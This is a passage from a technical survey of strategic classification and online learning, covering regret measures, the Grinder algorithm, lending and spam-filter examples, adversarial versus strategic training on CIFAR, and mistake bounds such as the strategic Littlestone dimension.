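Retraining does not settle in this example either. It moves the cut-off from 5 to 4, the spammers adjust, and on the new mail a cut-off of 5 would have made only 5 errors, so the learner moves back. No mixture of cut-offs keeps external regret below 1.6 per 100 messages. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) similarly reports that retraining that converges when every agent edits swings between two extreme classifiers when even a tiny, randomly chosen share of agents never edits.

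A different construction leads to the same incompatibility. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, define a learner's reward by its recent moves:

- It earns ½ if it repeats the action that it took in both of the last two rounds.
- It earns 1 if its last two actions were the same and it now switches.
- It earns 0 if its last two actions differed, whatever it does now.

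A learner that never switches earns ½ per round, which is the most a learner can average in the long run. In each round, however, switching would have earned 1, so its external regret is linear. A learner can have sublinear external regret only by earning almost nothing, which makes its policy regret linear.

The 2018 paper argues that such cases may not arise when the opponent is self-interested, and proves that they cannot if both sides use stable no-regret algorithms. A stable algorithm changes its behaviour only slightly when the other side's last few moves change. Spammers who best-respond to each new filter are not stable, because a new filter can change their messages completely. The four-message example shows that the two measures can conflict even though these spammers are self-interested. The 2018 result covers senders who adjust gradually, which may be closer to how spammers behave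 when they cannot see the filter.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret to games in which each move also changes the situation the players face next, and again finds external regret inadequate against opponents who adapt. These results show that the conflict does not depend on one set of numbers. They don't show how often it occurs in practice, which is hard to measure because real data sets seldom include the true features.

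### Grinder

To keep Stackelberg regret low, a learner needs to know how filters it did not use would have done against senders who responded to them. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Grinder, recovers part of this information from the limit on editing. If senders can move their features by at most δ, the true features lie within δ of the report. The sender's report to any other filter would also lie within δ of the true features, and so within 2δ of the actual report. If every point within 2δ of the actual report falls on the same side of the other filter's line, the learner knows what that filter would have predicted and can check the prediction against the label.

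In the example, 2δ is 0.2. When the learner uses h, D's report is 0.23 from the line of h′, on the side where h′ delivers, so h′ would certainly have delivered D. C's report is 0.22 away on the other side, so h′ would certainly have blocked C. A's and B's reports are within 0.07 of the line, so the learner draws no conclusion about them. A and B are the spam messages that external regret wrongly counts as caught by h′.

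Grinder applies this idea to all linear classifiers at once. It treats each classifier as a point whose coordinates are its weights, w. A reported message z with d features then defines two parallel planes in the space of classifiers, w·z = 4√d·δ and w·z = −4√d·δ. Classifiers above the upper plane would certainly have delivered the message, and those below the lower plane would certainly have blocked it. The outcome for classifiers between the planes is unknown. This test is cruder than measuring distances and misses some valid inferences, but its boundaries are flat.

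1. Grinder chooses one piece of the space at random. It favours pieces with few estimated errors but gives every piece some chance, in proportion to its volume. It then publishes a random classifier from that piece.
2. It sees the report and the label, and cuts every piece that either plane crosses.
3. For each piece outside the gap between the planes, it works out the loss and divides it by the probability that the round would reveal that piece's loss. This makes the estimates right on average, because losses that the learner rarely sees count for more when it does see them.
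4. It lowers the weight of pieces with high estimated losses.

All classifiers in a piece have the same history of estimated losses, so Grinder can handle infinitely many classifiers with one weight per piece.

The inference relies on the limit δ, not on the sender's motive. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, notes that the results do not need agents to best-respond rationally, as long as they stay within δ. The learner must know δ and have an oracle, a procedure that supplies the probabilities in step 3. Calculating these exactly involves the volumes of many-sided shapes, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Chen and colleagues therefore present Grinder as a result about information, not as a fast algorithm. An approximate oracle with error at most 1/√T gives regret of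 the same order.

They tested Grinder against EXP3 in simulations of 1,000 rounds, using an approximate oracle based on logistic regression in some runs. Grinder did better throughout, though its lead shrank as δ grew because Grinder could infer less. In the earlier version's simulations, where only spammers edited, the two performed about equally in some cases where most agents were spammers.

### How good the bound is, and when it says nothing

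Let V be the volume of the whole space of classifiers divided by the volume of the smallest piece that Grinder creates. Its Stackelberg regret is at most of order

√(T · log(TV) · log V).

Chen and colleagues also prove that for any learner there is a sequence of cases on which expected Stackelberg regret is at least

(1/(9√2)) · √(T log V),

where the smallest piece is now the one that the true messages themselves carve out. The two bounds differ mainly by a factor of √log(TV). With a million messages and V equal to a million, the lower bound is roughly 300 errors and the upper bound, without its constant, about 19,500.

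The proof of the lower bound divides the rounds into log V phases. Within a phase, the selector sends the same message every round and draws its label from a slightly biased coin. The learner incurs regret while finding out which way the coin is biased. The selector then chooses the next phase's message so that some classifier that was best in all earlier phases can still be best. No agent edits anything in this construction, so the difficulty comes entirely from the selector and would exist without a manipulator.

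Since V depends on the messages, the selector can make it very large by placing each new message to split the remaining good classifiers again. If each message halves the smallest piece, log V grows in proportion to T, and the upper bound exceeds the number of messages, so it guarantees nothing. The lower bound also becomes linear in T, so no other algorithm could do better on such sequences.

Hutton and colleagues avoid this dependence on the data by working with a finite class of classifiers on a known manipulation graph. In this setting, their regret bound is sublinear on every sequence.

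## How the manipulator's aim changes the accuracy a learner can reach

Regret doesn't count the errors of the best classifier itself, and these depend heavily on what the manipulator wants. To isolate this effect, suppose that cases arrive at random from a fixed distribution, so the selector is neutral, and that the learner has settled on one classifier. We can then compare two manipulators who can make the same changes to a case, one who wants the classifier to be wrong and one who wants the case accepted.

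### One classifier under two losses

Let U(x) again be the manipulation set of a case with true features x, and assume it includes every alteration that a self-interested agent would make, if necessary, to be accepted. A positive case is one that deserves acceptance, such as a borrower who will repay. The two losses count errors as follows.

| True label | Robust loss counts an error if the classifier | Strategic loss counts an error if the classifier |
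|---|---|---|
| Negative | accepts some features in U(x) | accepts some features in U(x) |
| Positive | rejects some features in U(x) | rejects all features in U(x) |

On negative cases the two losses are equal. If U(x) contains accepted features, both the hostile manipulator and the self-interested agent will report them, the first to cause an error and the second to get the loan. If it contains none, neither can cause an error.

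On positive cases they can differ, because the self-interested agent now wants the same outcome as the learner, while a hostile manipulator needs just one rejected report to cause an error. Since U(x) always contains at least x, a case with only rejected reports also has one rejected report, so strategic loss is never higher than robust loss. The losses differ exactly when a positive case can reach both sides of the classifier's boundary. Averaged over all cases,

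robust error rate = strategic error rate + share of cases that are positive and can reach both sides.

A bound on robust loss also bounds the loss from self-interested agents with the same manipulation sets. But low strategic loss doesn't guarantee low robust loss, because the classifier may rely on positive cases moving towards acceptance, and a hostile manipulator would move them the other way.

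### Twenty per cent or none

Suppose a lender's applicants have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those at 0.5 or above will repay, and the rest will default. Manipulation can change a score by up to 0.1.

Against a hostile manipulator, every classifier, whether or not it is a cut-off, errs on at least 20 per cent of these applicants. The proof pairs each defaulter whose score x lies between 0.3 and 0.5 with the repayer whose score is x + 0.2. The manipulator can raise the first score and lower the second so that both applicants report x + 0.1. The classifier must then give both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The pairs cover everyone from 0.3 to 0.7, which is 40 per cent of applicants, and the classifier errs on at least half of them.

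Against self-interested applicants, a cut-off of 0.6 makes no errors, because every repayer can reach it and no defaulter can. The table gives the error rates of three cut-offs under four assumptions, including Dong and colleagues' assumption that only the negative cases edit.

| Cut-off | Nobody edits | Only defaulters edit, to get a loan | Everyone edits to get a loan | A hostile manipulator edits |
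|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The hostile column has the same value in every row, so a lender that minimises robust loss has no reason to prefer a cut-off of 0.6 to one of 0.4, even though 0.4 wrongly accepts a fifth of all applicants if they merely want loans. Because 0.6 is optimal in both models, the assumption about motive in this example changes the error rate the lender can guarantee but does not require a different rule. A lender unsure of the motive loses nothing by choosing 0.6, unless many applicants do not edit. If nobody edits, 0.6 rejects every repayer between 0.5 and 0.6, who make up 10 per cent of applicants.

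The difference in accuracy grows if the selector also chooses the worst applicants for the learner. With self-interested applicants, the cut-off of 0.6 still never errs, because it classifies every possible applicant correctly. With a hostile manipulator, the selector could send only applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, and the same cut-off would be wrong every time.

### Pairs that no classifier can tell apart

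The pairing argument works for any distribution. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that it also gives the exact answer when the learner can use any classifier. Suppose the two classes are equally common. Match every negative case with a positive one, and charge 0 for a pair that could end up with the same reported features and 1 for any other pair. If C is the lowest possible average charge, the lowest possible robust error rate is

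(1 − C)/2.

In the lending example, 40 per cent of each class can be matched at zero cost, so C is 0.6 and the lowest robust error rate is 20 per cent, as before.

They also worked out the answer for bell-shaped distributions, where the best rule depends on whether the manipulator is hostile or self-interested. Suppose defaulters' scores follow a bell curve centred on −1 and repayers' scores follow one centred on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an edit can shift a score by up to 0.5. If nobody edits, the best cut-off is 0, with an error rate of 15.9 per cent. Against a hostile manipulator, the best cut-off is still 0, but the error rate rises to 30.9 per cent, and their theorem shows that no other classifier could do better. Against self-interested applicants, the best cut-off is 0.5, which exactly cancels the edits and brings the error rate back to 15.9 per cent.

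Choosing the wrong one of these rules raises the error rate fairly little. The cut-off of 0 has an error rate of 18.8 per cent on self-interested applicants, about three points higher than necessary, and the cut-off of 0.5 has an error rate of 32.9 per cent against a hostile manipulator, two points higher than necessary. The manipulator's motive, which the lender cannot control, makes a difference of 15 points.

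### When self-interest does not help

Raising the acceptance threshold restores the original accuracy in these examples because everyone who edits moves in the same direction. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, explain why this extends to linear classifiers with any number of features, if the cost of an edit is the distance moved. Every agent who edits moves straight towards the boundary, so the learner can move the boundary back by the distance agents are willing to travel. It then accepts the same agents it would have accepted without any editing.

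That fails when the boundary has to curve sharply or the positive cases sit in small pockets. For example, suppose a benefit is meant only for people with a score between 0.45 and 0.55, but everyone wants it. Scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people can edit theirs by up to 0.1. If the agency accepts even one reported score, everyone within 0.1 of it will claim, so at least 10 per cent of the population will claim without being entitled. Refusing everybody also produces 10 per cent errors, because 10 per cent of people are entitled. The agency therefore can't do better than refuse everyone, although it could make no errors if people couldn't edit their scores.

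A hostile manipulator would do no more damage here. Refusing everyone is still wrong only for the 10 per cent who are entitled, and no rule can have a lower error rate, because each entitled person can be paired with someone 0.1 higher who is not entitled. So the gap between the two models, 20 points in the lending example, disappears when the positive cases have negative ones close by on both sides.

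Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that, for any number of features, there are distributions that an unrestricted classifier could sort perfectly if nobody edited their features, but on which no classifier beats always predicting the more common label once agents respond. The one-dimensional version places a negative case just to the left and just to the right of every positive one. Another of their distributions limits accuracy to 0.5 + 1/(2α + 1) when agents will move up to α units, where α is a whole number. For α = 10, the limit is 54.8 per cent, slightly better than guessing.

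A more flexible classifier does not solve the problem. A neural network with enough parameters can approximate practically any boundary on the features it receives, but accuracy depends on which true features end up accepted. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that editing makes some patterns of acceptance impossible, including any accepted region small enough to fit inside an agent's reach. In their simulations with two overlapping bell-shaped classes, the best accuracy any classifier could achieve fell as the classes moved closer together and as agents' reach grew, though it remained well above what linear classifiers achieved.

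Strategic accuracy can reportedly exceed ordinary accuracy, but only if the learner is restricted to certain classifiers. The pattern of acceptances after editing is itself a rule based on the true features, so a learner that could use any rule could apply that one directly when nobody edits and reach the same accuracy.

### Image classifiers and opponents with narrower aims

The lowest possible error rate of a large neural network cannot be calculated this way, so researchers train networks against different opponents and measure the results. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) does this for networks that sort images into many classes, keeping the opponent's power fixed and varying only what it wants. In these batch experiments, a network trains once on a fixed set of images and is then tested on altered images, with no selector and no sequence of rounds.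 The results therefore bear on the accuracy a learner can reach, not on regret or the number of mistakes along the way.

When there are many classes, an opponent may gain from some errors and not others. Someone who tampers with road signs may gain if a car reads "stop" as "yield" but gain nothing if it reads "no left turn" as "right turn only". Ehrenberg and colleagues describe an opponent by a table u(y, y′), which gives the opponent's gain when an image of class y receives the label y′. An opponent who gains from every wrong label is the worst-case manipulator in robust loss.

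A learner rarely knows this table, so they let it name a set of tables that it considers possible, which they call an incentive uncertainty set. The learner then minimises its average error against the worst opponent in the set:

minimise over classifiers f the maximum over u in the set of the average error of f after u's best alteration.

If the set contains every possible table, the objective is that of adversarial training, the standard method for lowering robust loss, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. If the set contains only the table of an opponent who gains nothing from any label, the objective is that of ordinary training. Every set in between gives an objective between these two.

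Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The opponent could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, which is hard to see. An adversarially trained ResNet18 network classified 45.5 per cent of the images correctly against an opponent who was trying to cause any error. With no opponent it got 79.8 per cent right, 13.3 points less than the 93.1 per cent that the same kind of network reached after ordinary training.

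Opponents with narrower aims did less harm. The adversarially trained network's accuracy averaged 69.9 per cent when an opponent gained from only one wrong label per class, and 58.5 per cent when it gained from three. Accuracy also depended on which wrong labels the opponent wanted. Among single-target opponents, it ranged from 77.3 per cent down to 59.8 per cent, because making a dog image pass for a cat takes less alteration than making it pass for a truck.

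Larger networks have narrowed the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks but have not closed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 with ordinary networks. On unaltered images, the robust networks' accuracy averaged 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The most robust network classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 75.28 per cent under attack, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5 per cent on unaltered images.

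Part of the remaining shortfall may be unavoidable for the reason the pairing argument gives. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted that accuracy under these attacks would level off near 90 per cent however large the networks became. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some altered images no longer match their original labels, contrary to the usual assumption. In 2019, however, indistinguishable pairs explained only part of networks' errors. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the pairing bound for real image collections and found that trained networks made more errors than the bound required, and that the gap grew with the size of the permitted alteration.

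### Gains from knowing the aim, and losses from guessing wrong

Ehrenberg and colleagues next trained networks on the alterations that a particular opponent would choose, a method they call strategic training. When ResNet18 trained against the right single-target opponent, its accuracy under that opponent's attacks was 76.6 per cent, compared with 68.6 for adversarial training on the same sample of opponents. Its accuracy on unaltered images was also higher, at 90.6 per cent compared with 79.8. But when the opponent instead sought any error, the strategically trained network's accuracy fell to 30.2 per cent, compared with 45.5 for the adversarially trained network.

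The gains were much larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but they are hard to interpret because the strategically trained ResNet18 classified 76.4 per cent of attacked images correctly and only 53.9 per cent of unaltered ones. An attack should not make images easier to classify. With a single target for each class, the alteration itself most likely revealed the true label, much as heavy editing revealed spammers to Dalvi's filter. An advantage of that kind would disappear if the opponent picked different targets.

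A more realistic learner might know only the general type of attack. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested attacks that stay within a category (one animal for another) and attacks that cross between animals and vehicles. The figures below show the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that a different network, VGG, classified correctly under attack.

| Network trained to expect | Attacks within a category | Attacks across categories |
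|---|---|---|
| Attacks within a category | 50.9 | 48.5 |
| Attacks across categories | 23.8 | 69.8 |
| Any attack (adversarial training) | 46.4 | 56.8 |

Compared with adversarial training, strategic training for attacks across categories gains 13 points of accuracy under attack if the learner's guess is right and loses 22.6 if it is wrong. Training for attacks within a category gains 4.5 points or loses 8.3. In both cases the learner has to be nearly two-thirds sure of its guess before strategic training gives higher expected accuracy under attack. Strategic training is also more accurate when there is no attack. The three networks in the table classified 72.2, 80.3 and 67.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly, in that order, so a learner who expects few attacks could accept a less certain guess.

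Some networks were also trained mostly against the expected opponent and occasionally against a random one, to hedge against a wrong guess. More frequent training against random opponents reduced both the harm from a wrong guess and the benefit of a right one. Even a network trained entirely against random single-target opponents did worse against its hardest single-target opponent than an adversarially trained network did.

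Almost all these opponents gain only from the learner's errors, unlike the borrower who would repay and who spares the lender a mistake by raising their own score. The closest to that borrower are opponents who rank the classes, such as sellers who want their goods to look more valuable. If the network places an item too low, the seller's alteration can correct the error. Against these opponents, strategic training reached 61 per cent accuracy under attack, only 2.5 points more than adversarial training. The experiments therefore support the weaker argument for modelling motives, that a defender can stop guarding against attacks nobody wants to make. The lending example depends on the stronger argument, that some manipulators gain when the learner classifies them correctly.

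### Hostile and self-interested agents in one family

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* places the two kinds of manipulator in one model by giving every case a number r, the strength of its preference for acceptance. An agent with features x reports the features z that maximise

r × 1[h(z) = accept] − cost of changing x into z.

If r is 0 for everyone, nobody edits. If r is 1 for everyone, this is the standard strategic model. If r is 1 for negative cases and −1 for positive ones, the manipulator is hostile and wants every case misclassified. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) studies a similar generalisation and focuses on users who want the system to classify them correctly.

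In the lending example, a single formula gives the lowest possible error rate for the whole family. Let a be the furthest that defaulters' scores will rise to get a loan, and b the furthest that repayers' scores will rise, with b negative if the manipulator lowers them. The lowest possible error rate is a − b, or zero if b is at least as large as a, and a cut-off of 0.5 + a achieves it. With a equal to 0.1, the rate is zero if repayers raise their scores as far as defaulters do, 5 per cent if they raise them only half as far, 10 per cent if their scores don't change, and 20 per cent if a hostile manipulator lowers them by 0.1. The achievable accuracy therefore depends on how far positive cases move compared with negative ones, and hostile manipulation is one end of that scale.

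The paper is mainly about how many random examples a learner needs, which it bounds using a version of the VC dimension called the strategic VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases that the classifiers in H can accept and reject in every possible combination once the agents have responded. If it equals d, then on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best error rate in H with probability 1 − δ. The examples must be unaltered, and each must include the agent's preference r, which a lender could hardly observe. When r takes only the values 1 and −1, the strategic VC dimension equals a measure that Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal defined earlier for hostile manipulators.

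For linear classifiers on n features, the dimension is n + 1 for any bounded range of preferences, as long as the cost is a norm and a given change costs everyone the same. The ordinary VC dimension is also n + 1, so hostility makes no difference to the dimension. With one score, the dimension is 2 in both models, and the lender needs about the same number of examples to come close to its best rule. But the best rule makes no errors in one model and errs on 20 per cent of applicants in the other. The dimension measures how quickly a learner can find the best classifier, but not how accurate that classifier is.

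Differences among agents can raise the number of examples needed far more than hostility does. The paper constructs a class of classifiers, each accepting a single point, whose dimension is 1 if all agents have the same strength of preference but can be arbitrarily large if the strengths differ. When they differ, each accepted point attracts a different mix of agents, depending on who cares enough to move there. If the cost of the same change varies from agent to agent, the dimension can be infinite even for linear classifiers on two features and agents who all want acceptance equally. No number of examples then guarantees a good rule for every distribution.

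Manipulation graphs avoid that extreme by limiting the number of ways each case can be altered. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that if each case has at most k possible alterations, and the learner knows them, achieving low strategic loss takes at most about log k times as many random examples as ordinary learning. Going from 100 alterations to 10,000 doubles that factor.

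Preferences affect computing time differently from accuracy, and hostility can make learning faster. Suppose some linear classifier makes no errors after the agents respond, and the learner wants to find one that makes no errors on its sample. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* shows that, if a given change costs everyone the same, an efficient method exists whenever every negative case wants acceptance at least as much as every positive case does. This condition covers both hostile manipulators and the standard strategic model, where everyone wants acceptance equally. If preferences can be arbitrary, so that some repayers want the loan more than some defaulters do, the task is NP-hard. With a single score, keener repayers could only make the lender's job easier, because they would be willing to raise their scores further than defaulters would, leaving a whole range of error-free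 cut-offs. The hardness proof applies to finding the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample, and the paper leaves open whether some other efficient way of learning exists.

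## How many mistakes a learner must make when it sees only altered features

The lender in the last section had already settled on a rule, and its applicants arrived at random. For a learner that starts with only a class of classifiers H and faces a worst-case selector, the errors made while finding a good rule also count. The learner can make many more of these errors when senders edit their features and it sees only the edited ones. The learners in this section are given the manipulation graph and do not randomise, so the selector can work out each filter in advance.

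### Ten tags

Ahmadi and colleagues built their main example on a star, a manipulation graph whose only edges join a central node to each of Δ leaves. Suppose a message can carry one of ten tags in its subject line, or none. A sender can add a tag to an untagged message or remove the tag from a tagged one, but cannot do both. The untagged message is the centre, the ten tagged versions are the leaves, and Δ is 10. The class H has ten filters, and filter i delivers only messages with tag i.

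Suppose filter 7 makes no errors once senders respond to it. Wanted mail then has either tag 7 or no tag, because the sender of an untagged message can add tag 7. Spam has one of the other nine tags. Its sender can remove the tag, but filter 7 also blocks untagged mail. The learner only has to find the number 7.

If nobody could edit messages, the learner would make at most one mistake, because the tag on the first wanted message it blocked would identify the correct filter. The Littlestone dimension of H is therefore 1.

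### Why Halving never stops making mistakes

The Halving algorithm does what most of the remaining filters would do. Only one filter in ten accepts a message with any given tag, and none accepts an untagged message, so Halving blocks everything. The selector chooses a wanted message with no tag. Its sender sees that adding a tag would not help and leaves it unchanged, and the learner wrongly blocks it.

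The learner gains nothing from this mistake. If it judges the filters on the message as reported, all ten are wrong, and it discards the perfect filter with the rest. If it judges them on what the sender would have done in response to each, all ten are right, because the sender would have added whichever tag the filter required. The learner then can't eliminate any of them, and the selector can send the same message indefinitely.

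An obvious fix is to count best responses, so that each filter votes on whether a message would get through after its sender had edited it. All ten filters vote for the untagged message, and only one votes for each tagged version, so the learner delivers untagged mail and blocks the rest. The selector then sends spam with tag 3. The sender strips the tag, and the learner delivers the message, which turns out to be spam. Only filter 3 would have made this mistake, but the learner can't tell which tag the message started with, so it can't rule out filter 3 or any other. The selector can repeat this forever too, and it could have written out the whole sequence before the first round.

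Ahmadi and colleagues also rule out a third idea, finding a filter that lets through untagged mail, after editing, but no tagged mail. No such filter exists. If the filter delivers untagged messages, every spammer can get in by stripping a tag. If it delivers messages with some tag, spam that already has that tag gets in. If it delivers nothing, it blocks the untagged mail as well.

The learner can rule out filter 3 only by seeing spam with tag 3, and the selector has no reason to send any while it can cause mistakes in other ways. To make progress, the learner has to deliver tagged mail that most of its filters would block.

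### Lowering the bar for delivery

The biased majority vote of Ahmadi and colleagues does this with a much lower threshold than one half:

1. The learner delivers a reported message if at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the filters on its list would deliver that exact message.
2. If it delivers spam that it saw as z, it strikes out every filter that delivers z.
3. If it blocks a wanted message z, it strikes out every filter that blocks z and also blocks everything z can be changed into.

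The learner never eliminates the perfect filter. In step 2, z is a version the spam could take, and the perfect filter blocks every such version. In step 3, the sender gained nothing by editing, so z shows the true features, and the perfect filter delivers at least one version of that message.

Each mistake also removes at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the list. In step 2 this follows directly from the threshold. In step 3, the learner must have blocked z and all its neighbours, or the sender would have switched to a version that got through. That makes at most Δ + 1 versions, and fewer than 1/(Δ + 2) of the filters deliver any one of them. So fewer than (Δ + 1)/(Δ + 2) of the filters deliver any version at all, and the remaining share, more than 1/(Δ + 2), goes. After M mistakes at least one filter is left, so

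(1 − 1/(Δ + 2))^M × |H| ≥ 1, which gives M ≤ (Δ + 2) ln|H|.

With a threshold of s, each wrongly delivered spam message removes at least a share s of the list, and each wrongly blocked message removes at least 1 − (Δ + 1)s. Setting s to 1/(Δ + 2) makes these two minimums equal. With Halving's threshold of one half, the second minimum is zero or less whenever anyone can edit, so a wrongly blocked message is not guaranteed to shrink the list.

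With 1,000 filters and Δ = 10, the bound is 82 mistakes, compared with 9 for Halving when nobody edits. Hutton and colleagues mention a very crude learner that uses one classifier until it fails and then moves on to the next. It makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, here 999, and doesn't need to know the graph. The biased vote has the better guarantee only while Δ is below about 143. For messages with a hundred yes-or-no features, its bound is 704 mistakes if senders can flip one feature and more than a million if they can flip three.

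On the star, the biased vote makes far fewer mistakes than its bound allows. A tenth of the filters accept each tag, which is above the threshold of one twelfth, so the learner starts by delivering all tagged mail and blocking untagged mail. Senders of untagged wanted mail add a tag and get through. Spam with tag 3 also gets through, but the learner sees the tag and eliminates filter 3. After at most nine such mistakes, only filter 7 is left.

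### Nine mistakes that no deterministic learner can avoid

The selector looks at the filter the learner is about to use and picks a message accordingly:

- If the filter delivers untagged mail, the selector sends spam with any tag. The spam gets through, with or without its tag.
- If the filter blocks everything, the selector sends an untagged wanted message.
- If the filter blocks untagged mail but delivers some tag, the selector sends spam with that tag.

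The learner errs in every round, but each round rules out at most one filter in H. Any of the ten filters would have delivered an untagged wanted message, and tagged spam would have fooled only the filter that delivers its tag. After Δ − 1 rounds, at least one filter has made no mistakes, so the sequence is realizable. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes, even though H has only Δ filters and a Littlestone dimension of 1.

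The difficulty in this argument comes from the edits senders would have made in response to some other filter. They do little in response to the actual one, since editing can't help them in the second case and the spam gets through unedited in the third. A wanted untagged message is consistent with every filter in H, so the learner learns nothing from wrongly blocking it.

### When no filter is perfect

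In the agnostic setting, the selector can keep using the same strategy for all T rounds, so the learner errs T times. Each message fools at most one of the ten filters, so together they make at most T errors and the best one makes at most T/10. In general, the learner makes at least Δ × OPT mistakes, whereas in the first section's two-filter example, which had no manipulation, a deterministic learner erred twice as often as the best classifier.

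Ahmadi and colleagues match this up to constants with a weighted version of the biased vote. Every filter starts with a weight of 1. Instead of striking a filter out, the learner divides its weight by e, about 2.72, and it delivers a message if the filters in favour hold at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the total weight. It makes at most

e(Δ + 2)(ln|H| + OPT)

mistakes. With 1,000 filters, Δ = 10 and a best filter that makes 100 errors, that is 3,487. Over 10,000 messages this still means something. But if the best filter errs on more than about 3 per cent of the mail, the bound exceeds the number of messages and guarantees nothing. A deterministic learner can't do much about this, since on the star it may be wrong every time while the best filter is wrong once in ten. Randomised learners can escape the factor of Δ, which is one reason to study them separately.

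### An exact count for each problem

Two problems with the same Δ and |H| can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024) define a number for each hypothesis class and manipulation graph, and prove that it equals the smallest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee in the realizable setting.

Like Littlestone's dimension, it is the depth of a tree, but there are more kinds of mistake. If the learner wrongly blocks a wanted message x, it sees x, because no edit would have got the message through. If it wrongly delivers spam that started as x, it may see x or any of x's neighbours. A node x with Δ neighbours therefore has Δ + 2 branches, one for a wanted message blocked at x and one for each of the Δ + 1 versions of the spam the learner might see.

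H shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some classifier in H fits every observation on the path. A classifier fits "wanted, blocked at x" if it would deliver x after editing. It fits "spam seen as v" if it would block at least one message that could have become v, whatever the sender did. One such message is enough because the learner doesn't know which message became v. The strategic Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree. If nobody can edit, each node has two branches and this is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

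On the ten-tag star, a tree with the untagged message at every node works to a depth of nine. Ten of the twelve branches at each node are "spam seen with tag i", and each of these rules out one filter, while the other two rule out none. At least one filter therefore fits any path of nine steps, so the dimension is at least nine. It is exactly nine because a learner can guarantee that it makes at most nine mistakes.

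The selector can force as many mistakes as the tree is deep by walking down from the top. At a node x, it checks whether the learner's filter would deliver x or any neighbour. If not, it makes x a wanted message and takes that branch. If the filter would deliver some version v, the selector has the learner see spam as v and takes the branch for v. It can leave the spam's original features undecided because the learner never sees them, and a deterministic learner's next filter depends only on what it has seen. At the bottom, the selector takes a classifier that fits the whole path and gives each piece of spam original features that this classifier would have blocked. The argument assumes that senders with several versions that would get through may choose the one that suits the selector, even if their original message would have got through.

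To keep its mistakes within the dimension, the learner keeps a list of the classifiers that fit its past mistakes. It delivers a message if learning that the message was spam would lower the dimension of the list, and blocks it otherwise. Every mistake on spam therefore lowers the dimension. Suppose the learner instead blocks a wanted message x, and the dimension of the list stays at d. The learner must have blocked x and all its neighbours, so learning "spam seen as v" would also have left the dimension at d for every version v of x. There is then a tree of depth d for each branch below x, and joining these trees under x gives a tree of depth d + 1 that the old list shatters, which contradicts its dimension of d. So every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

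On the star the strategic dimension is nine times the ordinary one, but it can also be far smaller than both the ordinary dimension and Δ. In the earlier example of spam scores from 0 to 10, where senders can change only the decimals, the ordinary dimension and Δ are both infinite. But a cut-off of 4.5 delivers every message that scores between 4 and 5, since its sender can lower the decimals. The learner can always see the whole-number part, so it only has to find which of ten bands contains the cut-off, which again takes at most three mistakes. The extreme case in Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang is a graph in which every message can become any other. The dimension is then 1, because senders will get either everything or nothing through, and the learner knows which after at most one mistake.

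For the agnostic setting, Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang run many copies of this strategy, each with its own guess about when the mistakes happen and which original message lay behind each report. A weighted biased vote over the copies gives regret of order

Δ × OPT + Δ × d × (log T + log Δ⁻),

where d is the strategic dimension and Δ⁻ is the largest number of messages that can turn into any one message. If thousands of different messages can become the same bland greeting, only the logarithm of that number counts.

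### What the learner sees, and when

Everything so far assumes that the learner sees only the altered message, and sees it only after committing to a filter. Cohen and colleagues worked out how much each of these two restrictions matters. They used the Littlestone dimension of H, so their results also cover infinite classes.

Sometimes the learner knows a person's true features before it commits to a filter. For example, a customer may state a credit score when asking about mortgage rates, or a college may have seen an applicant's earlier grades. The learner can then choose a filter for that one person, and it makes at most on the order of Ldim × log Δ mistakes, where Ldim is the ordinary Littlestone dimension. On the star, this reduces the number of mistakes from nine to one. If the message is untagged, the learner publishes a filter that delivers only untagged mail. If it is tagged, the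 learner blocks everything until it wrongly blocks one wanted message, which reveals the correct filter.

The factor of log Δ is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose there are three messages, each with its own set of eight possible rewordings, and eight filters numbered in binary from 000 to 111, with one digit for each message. Filter j delivers the j-th rewording of a message if that message's digit in j is 1, and it blocks everything else. Without editing, the dimension is 1, because a single delivered rewording identifies the filter. With editing, a message can get through exactly when its digit in j is 1. Every combination of digits is possible, so the selector can force three mistakes.

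If the learner sees the features only after committing, the dependence on Δ becomes exponentially worse. Any deterministic learner can be forced to make at least Ldim × (Δ − 1) mistakes on independent copies of the star, one for each unit of dimension. Going from Δ = 10 to Δ = 1,000 triples log Δ but multiplies this lower bound by 111. It makes almost no difference whether the learner sees the true features or the altered ones afterward. On the star, seeing the true features would reveal which tag a spammer had stripped, but each mistake would still rule out only one filter, so the selector could still force nine mistakes.

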